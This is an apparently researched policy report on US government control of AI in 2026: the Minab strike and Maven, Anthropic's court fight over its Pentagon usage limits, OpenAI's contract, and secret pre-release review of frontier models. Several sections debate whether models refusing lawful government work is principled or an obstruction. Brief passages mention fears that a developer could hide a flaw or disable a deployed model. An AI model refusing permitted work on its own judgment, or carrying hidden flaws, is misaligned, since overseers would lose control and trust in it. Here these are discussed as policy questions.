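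On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two US cruise missiles had killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 156 to more than 180, the highest from Iranian state media. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame by July. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

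Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. An official told NPR in March that a preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault. The main explanation is that military records still listed the site as part of an Iranian naval base, to which it had once belonged. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019, but the Los Angeles Times reported that the analyst's note never reached the people planning the strike, partly because the military's computer systems did not exchange information.

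Other reports describe failures closer to the strike. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had included the school among its recommended targets, that some staff had trusted its recommendations too much, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site. Bloomberg linked the specialists' absence to staff cuts.

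How much AI was to blame is disputed. Semafor's sources blamed people, and Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own view, not a finding of the inquiry. These accounts can be reconciled. A person can approve a strike because software recommends it, and the software can recommend it because people failed to correct a record.

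### Responsibility inside a targeting system

NSPM-11 leaves commanders accountable for lawful use, and nothing reported about Minab suggests that software ordered the attack. But a human decision is a useful safeguard only if the person has the time and information to disagree. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Fifty teams working around the clock could have spent 72 minutes on each target. The actual review time could be much higher, because planners prepare many targets long before a war, or much lower if few people were available. At Minab, more time might not have helped unless a reviewer had also looked for newer images. Semafor noted that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance.

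Mistakes of this kind happened before AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies existing methods. The military would have to compare strikes planned with and without Maven to know whether it makes these errors more or less common. Faster planning could also raise the number of wrongful deaths by allowing more strikes, even if the share of mistaken strikes stayed the same.

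In the commercial supply chain, control over safeguards is split among several parties. For example, a targeting system could block recommendations for any site unless someone had checked recent images of it. The Pentagon could require this feature and Palantir could build it, while intelligence agencies would have to keep the records up to date. The developer of a language model inside the system could not impose it alone. Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". If he is right, the customer bears much of the responsibility for a missing safeguard, though Palantir would still be responsible for how its product presents a doubtful recommendation.

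A developer may not know how a military customer has used its model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). His uncertainty is plausible for a model on a classified network, but it means that the company cannot learn from a fatal error unless the customer tells it what happened.

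The Pentagon holds the evidence that would settle most of these questions, and is also under investigation. In April, investigators sent their findings to US Central Command, which runs operations in the region. An official told CNN that the later delay occurred because failures going back years had to be examined. Bloomberg's sources said in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a publication date by 26 October, and a month later the findings were still secret.

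## Who decides what a government may do with a model it has bought?

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, in March 2025 through contractors, which accepted a special usage policy. By January 2026 that policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, which the two sides mostly agreed on, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

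Both prohibitions depended on the customer keeping its word, because Anthropic could not technically enforce them on military networks. For most of 2025 the Pentagon did not object to them. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed one of its 2025 prototype agreements with the company.

### From usage policy to blacklist

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

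Amodei defended the limit on autonomous weapons by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, since a mistake could kill people. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that existing law was not written for what AI made possible, and that the model might gather more about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

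On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, Michael could not easily exempt Anthropic, because the rule applied to the whole department.

The Pentagon became more suspicious when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. According to Judge Lin's order, the record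 does not show what the executive was worried about or that Anthropic tried to stop anything.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might force it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. These threats are hard to reconcile because they treat Claude as both too dangerous to keep using and essential to the Pentagon.

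Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both men gave the military up to six months to phase out Claude.

The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and written, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

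### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. The company accepted use for all lawful purposes and said it had kept three limits: its models would not carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. Two of these are very close to the limits the Pentagon had just rejected.

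The limits differed mostly in how they related to the law. Anthropic's prohibitions applied even to legal uses. OpenAI's published wording on weapons applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. OpenAI said the contract held the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules in force when it was signed, even if the government later relaxed them. In early March, after public criticism, the company added a prohibition on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentional" leaves room for analysts to collect Americans' data while looking for something else.

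OpenAI also kept some technical control, because it runs the safety filters. Amodei dismissed this arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo published by the news site The Information. He is a direct competitor, and he may undervalue the filters, which can block requests. Anthropic's military deployments had nothing comparable. But a filter works mainly on the text of each request, so it often can't determine where a set of phone records came from or what an officer will do with the answer.

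### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that poses such a risk, but they define the risk differently, and Congress assigned challenges under them to different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on attacks through military suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
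| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious functions and other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions and other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Court that heard Anthropic | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Outcome | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

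Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It suspended the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. In August she ruled all three measures unlawful.

She began her reasoning on section 3252 with its purpose. Congress passed the law because it feared that foreign enemies would tamper with military technology, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". A company that openly negotiates contract terms fits that description poorly.

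The government's technical case also weakened during the lawsuit. In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before using it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining reason to single out Anthropic was distrust of the company.

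The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

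Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Rao joined. He read "manipulate" to include shaping a product in any way that denies some of its functions. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates its model each time it trains a new version to refuse certain requests. The definition, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It did not help Anthropic that it could not reach installed models, because the Pentagon would need newer versions and could not use systems "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

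Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the words around "manipulate" in the statute, such as "sabotage", limit its meaning to deceptive and intentionally subversive acts. She did not think Congress meant the statute to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also pointed out that the next supplier would, like Anthropic, have to choose between accepting the Pentagon's terms and risking a designation.

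Her reading seems better suited to AI. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's definition nearly every AI supplier is a potential supply-chain risk. The Secretary must still find that the exclusion is justified, but Katsas allowed him to make a "clean break" without studying each use of Claude by each contractor. A Secretary with that much discretion could threaten designation in any negotiation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words described a different threat.

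### Where the courts really disagree

The two rulings conflict less on the statutes than their outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, but held that section 4713 was broader. The courts do disagree about the Constitution, because they drew opposite conclusions from much the same evidence.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She relied on Hegseth's attack on the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and on Michael's claim, in his memo, that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and saw no causal link between the exclusion and the company's speech.

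The timing offers some evidence for both sides. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, which suggests that its refusal in February made the difference. But it had also kept its usage restrictions for about two years without punishment, which suggests that the public argument did. The memo names both as reasons. The contract dispute could plausibly explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude and told its contractors to do the same. It is a much weaker explanation for Trump's order, which covered agencies with no military role, or for Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work. The D.C. Circuit was not ruling on those two measures, so its account of the motive did not have to explain them.

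Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation. Lin thought a hearing would have cleared up the Pentagon's mistake about access to installed models. The D.C. Circuit held that the need for speed justified acting before Anthropic could respond. It added that any error was harmless, because Anthropic received the Pentagon's evidence on 19 March, replied, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June.

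### What remains in force

The cases concern what the government may do, beyond declining to buy, to a supplier that refuses its terms. Neither court required the Pentagon to buy a model with limits it disliked.

| Government measure | Who it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | The Pentagon's own purchases | Lawful, and Anthropic did not dispute it |
| Section 4713 designation | Pentagon systems, including contractors' work on them | In force |
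| Section 3252 designation | Suppliers to national security systems | Struck down |
| Trump's order to stop using Anthropic | All federal agencies | Struck down |
| Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic | Every company that works for the military | Struck down |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former security officials, including Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, supported the request, as did a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

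The full court had not granted a rehearing by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and the court may be more cautious about military supply. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal against her August decision too.

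The dispute hurt Anthropic's business before any court had ruled. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what conduct might make them a supply-chain risk.

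### The case for government control

The Pentagon's position is an argument about democracy as well as military effectiveness:

1. Elected leaders decide how to use force within the law, and voters can remove them.
2. A supplier that forbids lawful uses of a military tool takes over part of that decision.
3. Voters cannot remove the supplier's executives.
4. The armed forces should therefore not rely on a tool that comes with such limits.

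Anthropic accepted the first step. Amodei said in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He disputed the second, saying the company was describing what its product could safely do and had never objected to a particular operation. Michael gave a different account. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception. That arrangement would have involved the company in a military decision. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but even an occasional phone call could be intolerable to a commander under attack.

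The conclusion also does not justify everything the Pentagon did. The obvious response to a tool with unacceptable limits is to buy another one, and by May 2026 eight companies had agreed to put their technology on classified networks. The democratic argument would be stronger if every leading developer imposed the same limits, because the government would then have no other supplier and a few companies would in effect be making defence policy.

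### The case for the supplier's refusal

Companies can normally choose what to sell and for what purpose. Anthropic adds that a developer knows how its model fails, so it has good reason to withhold the model from work where failure would be deadly. Since the customer learns of the limits before signing, it loses nothing it was promised.

Joel Thayer, a lawyer at a think-tank close to the Trump administration, grants in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that becomes essential to military operations while keeping control over lawful uses. His objection has some merit, because a government locked in to a supplier may find that a limit that seemed acceptable in a trial is a serious obstacle two years later. In this case, though, it was the Pentagon that wanted to change the terms, and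 the supplier offered to help it leave.

The argument from expertise also supports one of Anthropic's limits better than the other. A developer may know more than anyone about how often its model misidentifies a target, although the Pentagon can run its own tests. But the developer has no similar expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should permit. Anthropic's limit on surveillance was a moral judgment, as the company partly acknowledged when it told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its values. A rule protecting such judgments would also have to protect a developer whose executives opposed a particular war and banned the use of their model in it.

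### How much does "lawful" exclude?

A contract term allowing any lawful use limits the government only as much as the law does. This matters most for surveillance, where much of people's practical protection used to come from the amount of labor required. Suppose an agency lawfully holds travel bookings, property records and public social media posts for a million people. If an analyst needs two hours to combine one person's records into a profile, profiling everyone would take two million hours, or about a year's work for 1,000 analysts. A model that does the same job for 10 cents a person would finish it for $100,000. The agency could then profile the population of a whole city without any change in its legal access to the records.

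The executive branch's own lawyers are also usually the first to decide whether a programme is legal, often in secret, and a court may never consider the question if the people affected don't know about the programme. Many of the detailed limits on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite and which NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security, ordered it to update. If a supplier agrees to any lawful use, the uses it has agreed to may therefore change after it signs. OpenAI's attempt to hold the government to the rules in force at signing is a sensible response, if a court would enforce it.

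Defenders of the term can reply that Congress and the courts should correct weak laws, and that a company's usage policy is a bad substitute. A company can change its policy overnight, under pressure from investors or the government itself, and it can't detect most violations on a classified network. But legislation on new technology often takes years, while a contract limit can apply from the first day. A contract limit also gives a government employee who sees a forbidden use a written rule to cite. The limit has some value as a temporary protection, provided the customer is free to refuse it.

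### Writing the answer into contracts

The administration has tried to settle the question through general contract rules. NSPM-11 bars disabling or changing deployed systems without approval, and it also has a rule on terminating contracts that officials can waive. The waivers could matter a great deal, because an agency that depends on a model may be unable to end the contract at once without harming its own work. Even when they were angriest, in February, Trump and Hegseth gave the military six months to replace Claude.

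The General Services Administration (GSA) drafted a standard clause, 552.239-7001, for purchases across the government. The version it published in March 2026, soon after the break with Anthropic, would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose. It would also have barred systems from refusing work because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. GSA issued a revised draft in June.

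NSPM-11's rule on disabling takes away a developer's power to change or withdraw a system. The developer could keep its usage policy but could not enforce it by switching the model off. The March draft also took away the power to set permitted uses. In the language of incomplete contracts, it gave the government the residual right to decide on uses nobody had foreseen.

A ban on refusals is also hard to apply to a language model, because a developer may train a model to refuse for several reasons at once, such as the company's values, a legal duty and a known technical weakness. If a model declines to calculate a drug dose because it often gets such doses wrong, a procurement officer could call that a discretionary policy or a safety feature. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because they were using the ordinary commercial version.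 Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to provide a suitable arrangement. Cases like this suggest that agencies can solve many refusal problems by choosing the right version, without an outright ban.

### When the vendor finds a dangerous fault

The rules on changing a system are easiest to judge when the developer and the customer both want to prevent harm. Suppose a military unit uses a model to summarise 2,000 field reports a day. The developer discovers in its own laboratory that the model sometimes confuses friendly and hostile forces when a report contains times from two time zones. About 60 reports a day contain such times, and the model gets 10 of them wrong.

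Anthropic could withdraw a hosted model within minutes, but it has no access to a copy installed on a classified network, so it can only warn the customer and offer a replacement. Claude models don't accept small updates as conventional software does, so Anthropic has to train a new model and put it through the government's checks. If training and approval take nine days and nobody acts in the meantime, the unit will receive 90 dangerously wrong summaries.

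Switching the model off would prevent those errors but leave most reports unread. At six minutes a report, a unit of five analysts on eight-hour shifts could read only 400 of the 2,000 reports that arrive each day, leaving 1,600 unread. Switching the model off would be right only if one wrong summary did more harm than 160 unread reports. That could be true if the summaries guide air strikes, but is probably false if they help to plan fuel deliveries. The developer doesn't know how the summaries are used, so in this case NSPM-11 is right to require approval before a company disables a system.

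The unit has a better option if the developer tells it exactly what triggers the fault. Staff can pick out the 60 reports with two time zones and read them in six hours, less than one analyst's shift, while the model handles the rest. The developer needs a fast way to reach an official with the right clearance and the authority to act, but it doesn't need the power to switch anything off. A good contract would require the developer to report a dangerous fault within hours and the agency to decide within a day whether to restrict the model.

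The D.C. Circuit's ruling could discourage that kind of openness. Under its reading of section 4713, a developer that changes a model so that it no longer performs some function may be manipulating the product, even if its motives are good. Officials would be unlikely to punish a company for a repair they wanted, but they might disagree with the company about whether a repair was necessary, especially if it made the model refuse more requests. A company already in dispute with the Pentagon would have reason to fear that officials would see the repair as manipulation. Contracts could reduce this fear by stating that a developer's report of a fault, or its request to withdraw a version, is not evidence of a supply-chain risk.

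The developer could still do little if the agency ignored the warning. It could refuse to supply the next version when the contract ended, but the agency would keep running the faulty one. The details would probably be classified, so the developer's employees could not tell the public.

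## How did the US government gain a say over when new models are released?

The US government's influence over when new models are released began with testing agreements that developers signed voluntarily. It developed separately from government purchasing, because buying a model gives the government no say over when the public gets the next one.

### Testing by agreement

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body created under President Biden, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major new models before and after public release, but the companies still chose the release dates. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not require anyone to publish test results and left out several frontier developers.

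The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated both agreements. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, because an ordinary version might refuse to write a cyberattack and testers would learn little about whether it could.

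CAISI's standing soon became less certain. Axios' *AI+ Government*, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that CAISI was ordered to take down the May announcement shortly after posting it because the White House was still working on its own plan. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a later Wall Street Journal report, also based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models.

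The White House had become more interested in testing because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities. Anthropic announced it in April and gave it only to selected partners. Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director met technology companies and trade groups to discuss such models. It was also considering a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments, according to anonymous sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Administration officials then disagreed about how strict and how mandatory testing should be, which delayed the president's order for weeks.

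### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3, as published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to set up a pre-release review, meaning government testing of a model before customers or the public receive it. It has four parts:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
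2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government may together choose those trusted partners, which are organisations that can use the model early.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they may have it before the public does. A participating developer could therefore wait well over a month before a general release.

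Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot use section 3 to require licences, but the order does not ban licensing under other laws, because section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under them. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those existing laws, which covers exports, against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

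The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that the order puts an intelligence agency in charge of judging commercial products. Developers cannot comment on a classified benchmark as they normally can on a civilian agency's draft standard. Foreign developers may also hesitate to hand a model to an American spy agency. The Congressional Research Service warned that government systems holding sensitive details of several companies' models would attract hackers.

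There is still a good case for early access. The government knows about threats and weaknesses that it cannot share with a company, and a few weeks' warning could let hospitals, banks and utilities fix their software before attackers have the same tool. The benefit depends on getting the model to the people who fix the software, and a long review can delay their access too.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first major test of the new approach, and it came before officials had finished the framework. The company had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June. OpenAI thought it might have to release the model in stages but did not expect officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

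An anonymous source told Axios that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who reportedly wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

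OpenAI's own assessment was less alarming. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company reported that Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the "critical" level of cyber risk in its internal safety rules. In tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmarks could not cover every way of combining the model with other tools.

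On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations. Its public statement said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that OpenAI chose them and passed on a list. But according to Quartz, Altman told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "customer by customer", which would let officials reject any of them. The memo is probably more accurate, since Altman was telling employees how the launch would work, although it also suited him to blame the government for a delay.

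OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. It called the preview the quickest route to a wider release.

CAISI tested the model further, even though the June order had given it no role by name, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites an anonymous source who said on 7 July that the administration had given the company a "green light". That night, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on 9 July.

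A White House official disputed this account. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when to release a model and how widely. But OpenAI itself, not only an anonymous source, said it had received a green light from the US government's leadership (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Both accounts can be accurate if the law required no permission and OpenAI decided not to launch without it.

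Most customers waited 13 days longer for GPT-5.6 than OpenAI had planned. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but he did not say what they were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made the model safer.

### A framework nobody can read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework required by the June order was complete. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The order classifies the cyber benchmark but not the framework, so many outsiders had expected to read the framework. The official said the administration would not "broadcast" every unclassified document, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

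Officials went through the document with companies the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, along with some smaller firms, according to unnamed sources in Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. What is publicly known about the contents comes from people briefed at these meetings, who spoke anonymously for Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*. They described these terms:

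- The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
- It leaves out open models, and states that nothing in it restricts them once their developers have released them.
- During the 30-day review, only a limited number of employees may use the model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who opens it.
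- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office runs it.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic, since an early version may behave differently from the final product. But testers then find any problems late, when the company has announced a release date and a delay is most disruptive.

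The exemption for open models is hard to justify on security grounds alone. Nobody can recall published weights, so review before release would be more valuable for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. The administration may have judged that review would put American open models at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, which it cannot review.

Secrecy also favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. Open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. The largest companies helped edit the draft, but a start-up that has never seen the rules cannot plan for a month's review or the cost of secure storage. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think-tank, objected to "secret, voluntary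 rules" for such an important technology.

A reasonable argument for keeping the benchmark secret is that a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. That argument does not apply to the rules on storage, confidentiality or the choice of trusted partners, because an attacker would learn very little if those were published.

### Releases from July to December

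Google gave the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, Forlini reported. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, raised greater concerns than GPT-5.6 because it was the first OpenAI model to cross the company's own "critical" cyber threshold. OpenAI paused the model about a month before release after it triggered safety protocols, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The company began a phased release on 3 September, initially limited to businesses (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

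By November OpenAI was releasing models much more freely. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers could use both that day, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

It is unclear how much officials had to do with the September and November releases. The government probably could not have approved customers one by one for a product on sale to every subscriber, but it could have tested GPT-6.2 privately for weeks beforehand without the public noticing anything unusual about the launch. Altman had predicted in July that the next review would be "much smoother". If he was right, government involvement will be harder to detect because it no longer causes a visible delay.

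Meanwhile, the White House began asking companies to supervise themselves. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text left open the possibility of making its steps law later.

In early December, the companies agreed the accord's first deadlines with a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is one of the task force's vice-chairs. Each company is to form a safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. As Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors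 to 'monitor model safety'*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an audit firm. The published commitments cover how companies check their own models and do not give officials a vote on release dates.

### Is this a licence in practice?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that several steps together created a licensing system for frontier models. He cites the government forcing one company's models off the market, a second company then accepting limits on its launch, and officials writing the rules for later launches in secret. He concedes that no single step created the system, and that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. He concludes that the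 president now controls the standards for frontier models, who can use them early, and when they are released, without clear authority from Congress.

A licensing system needs a standard for applicants to meet, someone to decide whether they have met it, and a penalty for going ahead without approval. The evidence for each differs.

| Condition | On paper, in Executive Order 14409 | In practice, with GPT-5.6 |
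|---|---|---|
| Standard | A classified threshold for which models count, but no pass mark | Officials reportedly wanted adequate safeguards; OpenAI made changes it has not described |
| Gatekeeper | The NSA director decides which models count; nobody decides whether a company may release one | Officials reportedly approved early customers and cleared the general release, which the White House denies |
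| Penalty | None | A reported warning, two weeks after the export order against Anthropic |

Conner's case is weakest on the standard for passing review. The benchmark can show that a model is dangerous enough to review, but the order does not set out what the developer must then do to pass. The two sides seem to have negotiated this for GPT-5.6. Negotiation can be worse for a developer than a real licence, because the developer cannot know in advance which changes will be enough. Conner warns that a president could also favour one company by letting its model through while holding back a competitor's, which would be hard to prove without a published standard.

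The evidence of a gatekeeper is much stronger, at least for June. OpenAI has confirmed that it limited the preview at the government's request, and Altman's memo described officials approving individual customers. But several offices shared the role. Two White House offices made the request, CAISI ran the tests, and two cabinet secretaries joined the talks. OpenAI had to satisfy all of them without knowing whose agreement would be final.

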